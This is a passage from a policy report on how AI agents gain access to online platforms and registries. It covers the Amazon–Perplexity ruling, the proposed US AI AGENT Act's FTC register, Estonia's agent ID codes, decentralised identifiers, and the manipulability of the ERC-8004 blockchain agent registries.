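If agents can lawfully use the ordinary website, their users depend less on registries. In the earlier loss formula, the browser is one of the routes that keep r high, so losing it would greatly increase the loss from exclusion. Shops that can refuse agents at the ordinary website can make them meet whatever conditions apply at the agent checkout, such as holding a credential from a particular issuer.

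The ruling favours a repairer who runs an agent on a laptop over a large company that hosts agents, whereas most credential schemes favour the large host. The repairer's agent works through the repairer's own browser, as Comet does. A company that runs browsers for its customers in a data centre contacts the shop from its own servers, so it faces more legal risk under anti-hacking law. That gives it more reason to seek the shop's permission, and a credential is a convenient way to prove it has that permission.

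### Three principles for agents' access

A few weeks before the ruling, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), including the philosopher Seth Lazar, proposed replacing this contest with public rules. Their paper, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, defends three principles.

People entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent. The paper compares the agent to someone who makes medical decisions for an incapacitated patient. The decision-maker has no separate right to decide, but blocking them also blocks the patient's own authority.

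One objection is that a service can forbid customers to share an account with a friend, so it should also be able to forbid them to use an agent. The paper replies that the friend gets a benefit they would otherwise have paid for, whereas an agent is never a potential customer. This reply is convincing about the software but less so about the company behind it. Meta, for example, could learn a great deal about Amazon's prices and customers from Muse. The paper would treat collecting training data on the side as a breach of the user's delegation, but Amazon would find this hard to detect.

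Platforms should disclose which agents they block or slow down, and why. Agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. But where a person could visit anonymously, an agent should by default have to show only that someone has authorised it.

**Proportional restriction.** A platform should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only if no milder measure would work and the benefits justify the drawbacks. Server load, fraud and other people's privacy can justify a restriction, but protecting a competitive position can't.

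US law currently gives these principles little support. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that businesses generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could treat secret blocking as deceptive, but they look mainly to legislation to create broader rights.

### The economics of a shop's veto

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use economics to reach a similar position. They define a delegation right as a user's authority to let an automated proxy use the privileges the user's account already has. The user must be able to cancel this authority, and the proxy can do nothing that the user couldn't. They compare three arrangements: the platform controls delegation, the user controls it, or the user controls it only if the agent is certified.

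In a simplified example with invented numbers, the repairer could spend time worth 60 teaching an agent which of a shop's parts fit which machines, and the agent would then save the repairer 100. If the shop can block the agent, it can wait until the teaching is done and then demand half the savings. The repairer would get only 50 for time worth 60, and so would not start. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

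If the shop can't block the agent, the repairer does the work. But the agent's developer may neglect security. Suppose spending 10 on security would prevent 30 of damage, only 6 of which would fall on the developer. The developer won't spend the 10, so the total gain is 100 − 60 − 30 = 10. If certification makes the developer spend it, the total gain rises to 100 − 60 − 10 = 30.

The best arrangement depends on the numbers. If the damage were 50 and the developer still bore only 6 of it, an unconditional right would produce a loss of 10, and the shop's veto would be better. Zhang and Xu likewise conclude that platform control is preferable where risks to identity, privacy or infrastructure dominate. Their simulations are illustrative and don't estimate the loss from Amazon's veto.

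Certification also costs money. The repairer wrote the agent and is its only user, so a certificate costing 50 would turn the gain of 30 into a loss of 20. A company with a million users would barely notice the fee. Under this arrangement a shop may still refuse any uncertified agent, so much of its power to exclude agents passes to whoever grants certificates. Software could easily test some requirements, such as a limit on requests, but someone would have to judge others, such as whether an agent collects more data than it needs.

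### Security, private data and advertising

Amazon's security concerns have some substance. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use these details from secure storage but can't see them. Amazon could avoid the problem by giving agents limited access through OAuth, so that they never handle a password, and by asking customers to confirm large orders. Under the proportionality principle, these milder measures count against a complete ban. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's cybersecurity evidence against Comet unconvincing, although it was deciding on an injunction and wasn't applying that principle.

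The privacy concern is stronger than the ruling might suggest. Comet's screenshots helped Perplexity in court because they meant its servers didn't need to contact Amazon. But they also give Perplexity images of pages in a customer's account, which could include past orders or the address of a friend who received a present. A customer can consent to sharing their own data but not the friend's. A rule requiring agents to hide such details before sending a screenshot would address this without excluding the agents.

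Advertising is where Amazon's interests and its customers' differ most. Amazon took in about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that goes straight to the right product skips the sponsored ones. Pattison and colleagues doubt that protecting this income justifies a ban, since the law lets people use ad blockers. But websites may also turn away visitors who use ad blockers, so the comparison doesn't establish their point. Amazon could instead charge for agents' orders, which would at least show customers what the advertising had been paying for. A small publisher whose only income is advertising has a better case for refusing agents than Amazon does.

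Amazon makes a different argument, that agents should work openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison fits a company that lists other shops' goods in its own storefront, but it fits the Assistant less well when a customer who already has an Amazon account uses it to buy one item, because that is closer to sending someone to collect a meal.

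### The risk of declaring an agent

Amazon complains that Comet and Muse don't identify themselves, but if they did, it could block them more easily. Suppose 60 of 100 shops refuse all agents but catch only a fifth of those that hide. An agent that identifies itself can buy from 40 shops, while one that hides can buy from about 88. A law that penalised hiding would make honest developers identify their agents and lose access to about 48 shops, while dishonest developers would have more reason to keep hiding theirs.

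The principles therefore need to take effect together. Pattison and colleagues think transparency is the most plausible subject for legislation, but a duty on agents to declare themselves would strengthen the shops' veto if it came before any limit on refusals. The duty on platforms to explain their blocks wouldn't make up for this. Amazon told Muse's users plainly in a pop-up what had happened, and Muse still couldn't shop there.

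An agent could prove only that a customer had authorised it, without naming its developer. The paper suggests this for people who could visit anonymously, but it might also help when customers log in. Amazon would know who the customer was, but not whether the software came from Meta or from a business partner. Amazon could still block every agent, but it would lose the partner's orders too. However, a shop also couldn't single out a developer with poor security, so someone else would have to vouch for the developer and withdraw that approval when necessary. A draft US Senate bill that proposes a statutory right of delegation would give part of that job to a government register.

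## Government registers of agents: the US AI AGENT Act and Estonia's agent code

If the law gives people a right to send an agent to Amazon, somebody has to decide which agents qualify. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, to keep a register of qualifying agents. Estonia's government also wants a state register, where people could list an agent that acts for them. Both plans were still bills in November 2026.

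Warner published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as part of a package, which his office announced in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5051, lists no other sponsor. The bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse if it isn't enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Warner will probably have to introduce it again.

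The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) finds four main parts in the introduced bill: a right to delegate, a duty on platforms to admit registered agents, duties that agents owe their users, and the FTC's register. All four also appear in the June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* from Senator Mark Warner's office. The time limits and exact wording discussed here come from that draft.

### What users would gain

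Every user of a "large online platform", meaning one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year, would have this right. Users could authorise an agent to shop, post or change their account settings on the same terms as they can themselves, and the platform would have to run an interface for such agents. The repairer could insist on sending an agent to Amazon, which is well above the threshold, but not to the parts shop, which is far below it. The threshold is sensible because the repairer could replace the parts shop more easily than Amazon.

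The definition also covers AI services, so a chatbot company with enough American users would have to open its product to other companies' agents. It would also need to be on the register to send its own agents to Amazon.

Platforms could limit the number of requests and charge agents that exceed the limit. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary of the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. The fee would have to be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. Lost advertising income isn't on that list, so Amazon could recover what it spends on serving agents but apparently not what it loses when they skip sponsored products.

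A platform with its own agent would have to give competitors' agents equivalent access. The law professor Ellen Goodman gives the example of Amazon and its assistant Alexa in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026). A customer could bring a different agent, and if they chose Alexa, it would have to act in their interest rather than Amazon's. Platforms also couldn't change their interface or terms of use to keep agents out. Amazon's pop-up telling Muse's users that they were breaking its Conditions of Use would no longer be enough to determine whether they could use Muse on Amazon.

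Each affected user would count as a separate violation when fines are calculated. The maximum fine for one violation of an FTC rule was about $53,000 in 2025, so a platform that unlawfully shut out an agent with 10,000 users could in theory owe $530 million. If it shut out only the repairer's agent, it would risk $53,000, and the FTC would have little reason to spend months on the case.

Even large fines may not produce real access. Goodman notes that the bill takes the same approach as the EU's Digital Markets Act, whose interoperability rules have been hard to enforce against Meta and Apple.

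### The register as a condition of entry

An agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use any platform's interface. Warner's office wants this to stop malicious apps from posing as tools for users, as the quiz app linked to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica did on Facebook. The worry is reasonable, because that app got people's data through Facebook's own interface for outside developers, and an interface that lets an agent buy things and write posts would attract criminals even more.

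Registration could be quick, because the FTC may let providers register by attesting that they meet its terms. The FTC or an approved certifier then has 180 days to evaluate them. The draft doesn't make clear whether an agent can start work during the evaluation. If it can't, the wait would do serious damage in this market. Muse went from its launch to more than half of the agent orders on Forter's network in about three months, and a competitor still being evaluated would have been unable to take orders during that time.

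Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't address agents that bypass the special interface by controlling the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does and the repairer's could. The registration duty in the draft applies only to the interface. But the draft also allows a platform to "revoke or deny access" for any custodial user agent, its term for an agent that a user has authorised, if the provider hasn't registered. The summary goes further and states that only registered agents will be able to act for users on large platforms.

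Amazon may already block browser agents by technical means, so the clause might change little in practice, but it could weaken the repairer's legal position. The ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* rests on anti-hacking laws that don't mention agents. With this bill in force, Amazon could argue that Congress had considered how agents should access websites and had chosen the registered route. The repairer would gain that route but might lose access through the ordinary website.

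The FTC could share vetting with independent certifiers, which would publish their own standards and assess agents periodically. A certified agent would be presumed to meet its duties unless someone showed otherwise. With several certifiers, a provider that one treated unfairly could try another. Every provider would still depend on the FTC, since only the FTC can remove a provider from the register.

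The test of a certifier's independence is also weak. No single platform or agent provider may own or control a certifier or supply most of its revenue, but a certifier that got 20% of its revenue from each of five large platforms would pass. Those platforms might all prefer strict standards that keep small agents out, and the draft lets certifiers set requirements beyond those in the law.

### People who run their own agents

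Davis Wright Tremaine reads the bill as assuming that consumers will get their agents from other companies. But the draft's definition of a provider also includes "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf", so the repairer would have to register with the FTC, as Meta would.

Leaving self-run agents out of the definition could have been worse, because platforms could then have admitted companies' agents and turned the repairer's away, as Chan and colleagues had warned. But including them protects the repairer only if registering is easy, and the draft neither provides a simpler procedure for individuals nor sets a fee. Almost anyone could register if the FTC offered a free form that took ten minutes. If it required a $5,000 security audit, Meta could easily pay, but the repairer would go back to ordering by hand.

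Some of the duties make little sense for a person who is both operator and user. The repairer's agent would have to avoid benefiting itself in ways that harm the repairer. It would also have to keep real-time records that the repairer, as user, could request from themselves, as operator. Nobody can waive these duties by contract or consent. That is a good rule when a large company writes the contract, but it also prevents people who run their own agents from deciding what risks to take with their own software.

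Operating alone would also make the repairer easier to remove from the register. If the FTC removed Meta, millions of people would lose their agent on the same day and their complaints would reach every member of Congress, while removing the repairer would leave only one person without an agent.

### How a register opened the telephone network

A government register doesn't have to strengthen gatekeepers. Goodman traces the bill's approach to the 1968 Carterfone decision, in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made telephone monopolies let customers connect other companies' devices to the network.

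AT&T, the largest of these monopolies, responded by requiring customers to rent a protective device from it and install it between their own equipment and the line. It argued that badly made phones could damage the network or injure its workers. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this arrangement with a register. Manufacturers could sell a phone for direct connection once tests showed it met published technical limits, and AT&T had no say. Cheap answering machines, fax machines and modems followed. From 2001 manufacturers could mostly test their equipment and declare compliance themselves.

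Like AT&T then, Amazon now has both real security concerns and a commercial interest in keeping outside products away. The FCC's register took the decision away from AT&T, which had a conflict of interest. The FCC could do this fairly because any two laboratories will agree on whether a telephone puts too much voltage on a line. The FTC would have to judge whether an agent is loyal, which is harder to measure.

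### The duties an agent owes its user

The draft's duties resemble those of a fiduciary, someone such as a lawyer or trustee who must put a client's interests before their own. An agent must:

- protect the user's data, and use it only to provide the service, never for advertising, profiling or sale;
- avoid benefiting at the user's expense or causing harm that someone could reasonably foresee;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
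- keep real-time records of what it does, and show them to the user on request;
- pass its authority to another agent only with the user's specific permission.

The data rules would address some of the problems with screenshots in Perplexity's browser. They cover information an agent sees about any identifiable person, not just its user, while working for that user. They wouldn't stop Meta from using Muse to collect Amazon's prices, because prices aren't information about a person.

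Other duties are much harder to apply. Davis Wright Tremaine imagines a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than they expected. The agent may have misjudged what the user wanted, or its developer may have steered it towards hotels that pay commission. Goodman warns that an honest mistake about a user's wishes will be hard to tell from self-dealing. The required records may not settle the question, because an agent's explanation of its reasoning isn't reliable evidence of why it acted.

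The duties' vagueness matters because the FTC can exclude a provider by deregistering it for breaking them. The draft is inconsistent about how serious the breach must be. Under one clause, the FTC must write rules for deregistering any provider with an agent that "has violated" the duties, which could mean one violation by one agent. Another clause refers to a "pattern or practice" of violations by the provider, and the summary mentions repeat violations. On the broadest reading, almost every provider would be open to deregistration. If an agent with a million users handled 10 orders a year for each and got one in 100,000 badly wrong (all invented figures), it would still make 100 serious mistakes a year.

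### Refusal by a platform and removal by the FTC

The draft AI AGENT Act gives an agent's provider detailed protection against a platform that refuses the agent for security or privacy reasons, but very little protection against the FTC.

| | Platform refuses an agent for security or privacy reasons | FTC deregisters a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The agent loses one platform | All the provider's agents lose the interface on every large platform |
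| Grounds | Standards the platform has published, as far as they are reasonably necessary against a threat | Violation of the duties to users |
| Reasons | The platform must send them to the provider and report them to the FTC | Left to rules that the FTC will write |
| Time to fix the problem | 14 days, in brackets because the number is provisional | None in the draft |
| Appeal | To the FTC | None in the draft |
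| Public record | The platform's report, with personal and business secrets removed | None in the draft |

The protection against platforms is weaker than it looks. The agent stays locked out during the 14 days until its provider shows that it meets the standard, and the FTC has no deadline for deciding an appeal. The FTC may admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted, so the platform supplies much of the evidence. In a dispute over Muse, for example, Amazon would write the report on how Muse handles passwords, and the FTC would consider whether that report supported the refusal.

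A platform could also refuse an agent on a ground that doesn't trigger these protections. If it turns away an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", it doesn't have to give reasons, allow time to fix the problem or offer an appeal. A platform that wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore have a reason to describe a security problem as fraud, though the provider could still file a general complaint with the FTC.

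A provider contesting deregistration would have to rely on general law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 allows people to challenge a federal agency's final decisions in court. It also normally requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to comply before revoking a licence, which the Act defines to include a registration. This requirement doesn't apply to wilful violations or where public health, interest or safety requires faster action, and the FTC could often claim one of these exceptions when an AI agent has access to people's money.

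A court case also takes time. If an agent's users place orders evenly across five large platforms and one refuses the agent, the provider loses a fifth of its orders, and the other four platforms keep it in business while it appeals. Deregistration stops all of the orders at once, so a small company that wins in court nine months later may have no customers left.

There are good reasons to let the FTC act fast. A provider that is emptying its users' bank accounts could do great harm with 14 more days of access. Warner's office promises in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) that the register will be able to "quickly curtail products that violate consumers' trust". An emergency suspension that expired unless a judge extended it would also allow quick action, but the FTC would have to go to court to keep it in place. The draft allows the FTC to write such a rule but doesn't require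 it.

### The FTC after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress designed the FTC in 1914 to be hard for a president to control. It has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can be from one party. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without relying on any of these grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire commissioners of independent agencies.

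Goodman concludes that anyone designing consumer protection now has to expect a more political FTC. She thinks some of the bill's provisions, "especially the registration requirement", may assume too much independence.

This is serious because it is combined with vague duties. Suppose a president wants to punish an AI company whose chief executive supports the opposition. The FTC could investigate whether the company's agents have ever acted against a user's reasonable expectations, and with millions of users it would be sure to find cases. It might never have to deregister anyone. The company would know that the investigation could lead to deregistration, and its chief executive might stop giving money to the opposition. Apple removed ICEBlock at the request of an official who had no register to remove it from, and a request from the FTC would be backed by the threat of deregistration.

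The FTC can already investigate and sue AI companies, and a hostile president doesn't need a register to harass them. But the FTC usually has to win a case or complete a formal hearing before it can make a company stop, and the company keeps its customers in the meantime. Under the draft, a company can operate on large platforms only while the FTC keeps it on the list.

Without the bill, Amazon can keep blocking whichever agents it likes, and a user of Muse can't appeal to anybody. For most users in most years, an agency that rarely removes anyone from its register would be better than a shop that refuses nearly everyone. The bill is dangerous in the unusual year when a government wants to use the register against its opponents. Congress could keep most of the benefit at lower risk by giving people the right of access directly and letting the FTC ask a court to suspend dangerous agents. Malicious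 apps would then get in more easily at first, since nobody would have checked them beforehand.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's residents already have a state-issued digital identity. Each has a personal code, and most use cryptographic keys on an ID card or phone to sign documents and log in to banks and public services. They can also authorise someone else to act for them in many official matters.

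In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan to give AI agents ID codes too. Stan (2026) writes in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* that the codes are meant to spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity. An agent with its user's full login can do anything the user can, from reading medical records to selling a house. With its own code, it could have limited powers that the user controls, according to The News International's *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities* (2026). The government also wants to track AI systems' decisions, Aldane (2026) reports in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*.

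Luukas Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, calls Estonia's plan modest in a personal essay, *Built for Delegation*. He says it would extend the country's existing system for identity and delegated authority to agents without making them legal persons. He rejects the suggestion in some of the press coverage that Estonia was about to give bots legal rights.

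The plan has since narrowed. At first, both people and companies were to register agents, and one person could have several. By October the draft let only individuals register agents, one each, and the government would see how that worked before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). A shared register would link the agent's code to the person, so authorities could check whom an agent was acting for.

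Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, defends the plan with everyday examples. People already let agents analyse their emails, check their bank balances and compare mobile phone plans. An agent can find a cheap flight, choose a seat and pay, and its user may give it their credit card details to do so. Vahtras sees sharing these details as a security risk and a reason for the state to regulate agents.

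Experts replied that the register could create security risks and fail to achieve its goals, according to Daily Baltic, citing the public broadcaster ERR. The plan could fall short in the flight example because the agent would still have the card number, even if the airline could use a registered code to identify whose agent was calling. A payment token limited to one airline and €200 would protect the user better, and card networks can already issue one without knowing any agent code.

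Another program could also copy the code, so a service would need a signature from a key tied to the code. Even then, the register would show only whom the agent acts for. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) considers who authorised a particular action a harder question. If a hijacked agent presents a valid code and sells its user's shares, the register will correctly name the user, even though the user did not authorise the sale.

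The limit of one agent per person keeps the first version simple and prevents a spammer from registering thousands of agents, but it also defeats part of the plan's purpose. An Estonian repairer might want one agent to order parts and another to prepare tax returns, each with access only to what it needs. With a single code, the repairer has to leave one agent unregistered or have both share the code. If they shared it and someone hijacked the ordering agent, cancelling the code would also stop the tax agent. A shared code would also make the repairer easier to track across services.

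In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of Estonia's ID cards that could have let an attacker work out a card's private key. That November the government suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people, until their holders updated them. The decision was justified, and people could use a phone-based identity or visit an office in the meantime. The suspension also shows how quickly a state that issues nearly everyone's credentials can turn them off. A government could take the same technical step against one person's agent without attracting attention.

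Nothing in the plan suggests that the government intends this, and people without an agent code could still log in and do everything themselves. The draft also lets people register agents without generally banning unregistered ones. As with Aadhaar in India, the effect would depend on who later requires the code. The Estonian state would keep the register and also run many of the services that check it. If the tax office began to require a code, taxpayers could not switch to another provider as they could with an airline.

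The FTC's register would mainly list companies, while Estonia's would list individual people's agents. The FTC therefore couldn't cut off one customer of a large provider without affecting the rest, but an Estonian official could cancel a single entry. That would make it easier to stop one hijacked agent without affecting others, and just as easy to stop a critic's agent. Estonians can look up which agencies have viewed their records in several state databases, a safeguard that few countries offer. Extending this to the agent register would at least let people see who had been checking on their agents.

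Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026, Teige reports. It would amend the Public Information Act and needs a vote in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, to become law.

### Registering agents as companies

*How to Count AIs* goes further than either government by proposing a national registry of companies that people would own and AI agents would run. Such a company could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. Someone harmed by an agent could sue the company without having to prove which of a thousand identical copies had acted, and could collect damages if the company had enough assets.

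Forming a company for the agent has an advantage over the FTC's register, because company registration is rule-based and registrars don't assess whether a company is loyal to its customers. But a repairer whose agent orders two pumps a month would find it too much work to form a company, put money into it and file accounts. It could suit an agent that trades on its own for months, where the likely damage is larger and the owner can spread the cost over many deals.

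### Other official registers

China and the EU register AI products rather than individual people's agents. Chinese providers must file certain recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator, and since 2023 they have needed its clearance before offering many generative AI services to the public. The regulator can keep a product from everyone by refusing clearance, so the state doesn't need to check agents one at a time. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, but a shopping agent wouldn't normally be included.

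Singapore has chosen guidance over registration. In January 2026, its government published a voluntary framework advising organisations to give each AI agent an identity traceable to a responsible person or department. The organisation keeps its own records, and no official can remove an agent from them.

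## Decentralised identifiers and blockchain registries

An Estonian official could cancel someone's agent code because the state would keep the register. People can make a decentralised identifier (DID) themselves, without a registrar's approval. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's standards, approved the format in 2022. A register of agents that anyone can add to has also been running on Ethereum and other blockchains since January 2026.

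### From key pair to credential

A DID is a line of text in three parts, such as did:web:pump-agent.example. The middle part names a "method", a set of rules for creating and looking up DIDs, and the last part identifies the holder. Anyone who looks up the DID gets a DID document, a short file that lists the holder's public keys. If the repairer's agent used a DID to show the parts shop that a registered business runs it, the process would go roughly like this:

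1. The agent's software makes a key pair, puts the public key in a DID document and publishes the document as the method requires.
2. The repairer asks an issuer, such as a trade association, for a verifiable credential, which is W3C's format for signed statements.
3. The association checks the repairer's papers and has the agent sign a fresh number to prove that it controls the DID. It then signs a credential stating that this DID belongs to a registered repair business.
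4. The agent shows the credential to the shop.
5. The shop looks up the agent's DID, gets the public key and has the agent sign another fresh number.
6. The shop looks up the association's DID in the same way and verifies the signature on the credential.
7. The shop checks that the association hasn't revoked the credential, and decides whether to trust the association.

With the did:web method, the DID document is a file on the holder's own website. The repairer can replace a stolen key by editing the file. But the repairer rents the domain name from a registrar, and the site needs a certificate from an issuer such as Let's Encrypt. If the registrar suspends the domain, the DID stops working. If the repairer forgets to renew the domain, a fraudster can buy it and publish a new key under the same DID. Manu Sporny, who co-edited the standard, calls such DIDs "as decentralized as the web is"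 in The Daily Swig's *DID has been designed to give users and organizations greater security*.

A ledger-based method stores a DID's public keys on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers copy and check. The holder replaces a key by signing a new entry with the old key. No registrar can suspend the DID, but nobody can reset it either. Unless the holder has set up a recovery key, they lose the DID if they lose the private key, and a thief who copies the private key can replace it and lock them out.

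### The objections by Google, Apple and Mozilla

W3C's members reviewed the decentralised identifier (DID) standard in the summer of 2021, and three browser makers formally objected. IIW's *14C/ Formal Objections on the DID Spec*, notes from an identity workshop, reproduces their arguments. Google wrote that the standard was useful only with DID methods, none of which had got past provisional status. It asked W3C to wait until at least three methods were ready. Apple wanted at least one method that worked "out of the box".

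Mozilla thought the standard might not be fixable. It counted more than 50 methods without any interoperable implementations, and argued that developers had more reason to invent another method than to support an existing one. Google and Mozilla noted that one listed method, did:ccp, ran on a single server, so a "decentralised" identifier could be completely centralised. All three companies objected to methods that used energy-intensive blockchains. Ethereum has since stopped using proof of work, the technique responsible for its high energy use.

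The working group replied that W3C had told it not to work on methods, and that software could already turn more than 100 kinds of DID into the same kind of document. The group's supporters complained that the objectors had barely taken part before the final vote, and some suspected the objectors of protecting their own businesses. But one workshop participant warned against ignoring so many important companies.

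W3C's director overruled the objections on 30 June 2022 (W3C, *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0*, 2022). The director noted that standards often improve after their first version (reported in The Daily Swig, *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities*), and told the group to produce standard methods next (quoted in Yasskin, 2023).

More than three years later, W3C's members were still discussing a charter for a separate group to do this, as the minutes of W3C's *DID Methods WG Charter Discussion* (2025) show. Meanwhile, the number of methods had passed 200, according to ToIP's *2025-09-16 Meeting Notes* (2025), and an industry foundation had begun a review to decide which to recommend. The standard for looking up DIDs has moved faster and reached the trial implementation stage in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September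 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026).

The objectors were right about the practical problem. No shop will support 200 DID methods, so the companies that write shops' software will choose which DIDs work. A short list of standard methods would also leave some out, but W3C would at least choose the list in public.

### What an ERC-8004 entry holds and costs

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three blockchain registries for agents whose operators don't know each other. The identity registry lists agents, the reputation registry collects ratings, and the validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The first two went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no validation registry working by mid-May on the three networks it studied.

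An identity entry has a number, the owner's blockchain address and a link to a registration file. The file gives the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other software can reach the agent. The owner can also name a wallet for payments. Nothing in the entry proves the owner's real identity, and Ethereum's *ERC-8004* warns that the registry can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. The entry is also a token that its owner can sell, so a fraudster can buy an agent's number and the good ratings that the previous owner earned.

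Registration requires no approval or deposit. The owner pays only the network's transaction fee, which varies with traffic. Submitting a rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base, a network connected to it, so registering probably costs cents too.

By 1 September 2026 the identity registry held 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 networks, according to an updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025). Few seem to be working agents. Xiong and colleagues examined 173,473 registrations made by 13 May on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid file and at least one declared service. These total about 12,000 registrations, and their declared services may not work.

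### Bought ratings

The reputation registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can open another wallet and rate them from there. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first funds and flagged groups with a common source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Some of these reviewers could be genuine, because strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange might also share a source. But at least 98.7% of the ratings on each network came without proof of payment or a link to a task, which also suggests few reviewers were real customers.

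Raising a score is cheap. Suppose an agent has n ratings that average m, and its owner wants to raise the average to t by adding ratings of 100. The owner needs

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t)

extra ratings, rounded up. With 10 ratings that average 80, reaching 90 takes 10 more and costs less than 3 cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that one is enough.

Lowering a competitor's score is even easier, because the registry accepts negative ratings of almost any size. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. If shops relied on the plain average, a competitor could ruin the repairer's score for a fraction of a cent. The repairer could post a reply, but only the reviewer could withdraw the rating.

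Little money depends on these scores yet. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total.

The specification relies on users of the registry to guard against fake ratings by counting only reviewers they trust. Most shops would probably pay a company to choose those reviewers, which would give that company much the same power over ratings as Experian has over its scores. Xiong and colleagues suggest requiring proof of a real transaction and making influence cost more when more money is at stake. Proof of a transaction would stop the cheapest attacks. But if ratings were weighted by payment, a repairer who buys two pumps a month would have almost no say.

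### Other designs for agent registries

Singh and colleagues compare five registries and formats for describing agents. Each leaves somebody able to keep an agent out:

| Design | How it works | Who could keep an agent out |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | A central list of tools for agents, whose publishers log in through GitHub | The list's operator or GitHub |
| A2A Agent Cards | Developers describe their agents on their own websites | The domain registrar or the web host |
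| AGNTCY directory | Many servers share an index of signed records | Server operators, who can choose which other servers to accept |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | A company manages its agents in Microsoft's directory | The company's administrators or Microsoft |
| NANDA AgentFacts | Issuers sign facts about an agent | The issuers that others trust |

Several of the co-authors work at Cisco or MIT, where AGNTCY and NANDA began, so there is reason for some caution about their claim that AGNTCY avoids central choke points. They acknowledge that AGNTCY's usual signing service, Sigstore, relies on a partly centralised root of trust.

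*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) aims to make fake identities expensive without letting anyone cancel a real one. An agent enrols through one of several competing registrars. For the strongest kinds of identity, it needs a computer's security chip or a physical security token. Each chip or token can support only one identity, so if a token cost $30 (an invented price), a thousand fake identities of this kind would cost $30,000. Agents can also enrol with only a software key, but the registry marks this as the weakest kind of identity, and shops may refuse it.

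The repairer's laptop may well have a suitable chip. But if a previous owner enrolled the chip, the repairer can't use it for a new identity, because the registry never frees a chip for reuse.

Nobody in Drake's system has the authority to revoke an identity. If a registrar loses its accreditation, its agents can move to another registrar. But all the registrars write to a single registry run by one operator. Drake argues that this is necessary because, with several registries, one chip could get an identity from each. A governing body would supervise the operator and decide which manufacturers' chips to accept, much as browser makers decide which certificate authorities to accept. That body doesn't exist yet, and the draft has no formal standing at the IETF.

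### Where control can return

Stephen Wilson, who runs the consultancy Lockstep, told The Daily Swig that even if people own their DIDs, their credentials will still be "administered by external authorities". This dependence on outside issuers is the main weakness in the claim that decentralisation prevents capture. The repairer can make a DID in a second, but the shop wants a credential from an issuer it trusts. W3C finished the current version of its credential format in 2025, so the missing part is mostly institutional. *Law at the Speed of AI* found no widely trusted issuer for agents. If two large companies become the trusted issuers and 95 of 100 shops accept only their credentials, s in the loss formula is 0.95 for anyone both companies refuse, whichever DID method that person uses.

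Central control can also return through wallets, the apps that hold keys and credentials. An issuer might give credentials only to wallets it has approved, and Apple could remove a wallet from its app store.

Companies that look up blockchain records for others can also exclude people. Many Ethereum wallets read the blockchain through servers run by the company Infura. In March 2022 Infura changed its settings to comply with new sanctions and accidentally cut off users in Venezuela. The blockchain itself kept working, and decentralisation let users switch to another provider if they understood what had gone wrong and knew how to switch.

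Anyone who can upgrade the software behind a blockchain registry may be able to change the rules for every entry, so users should find out who, if anyone, holds that power.

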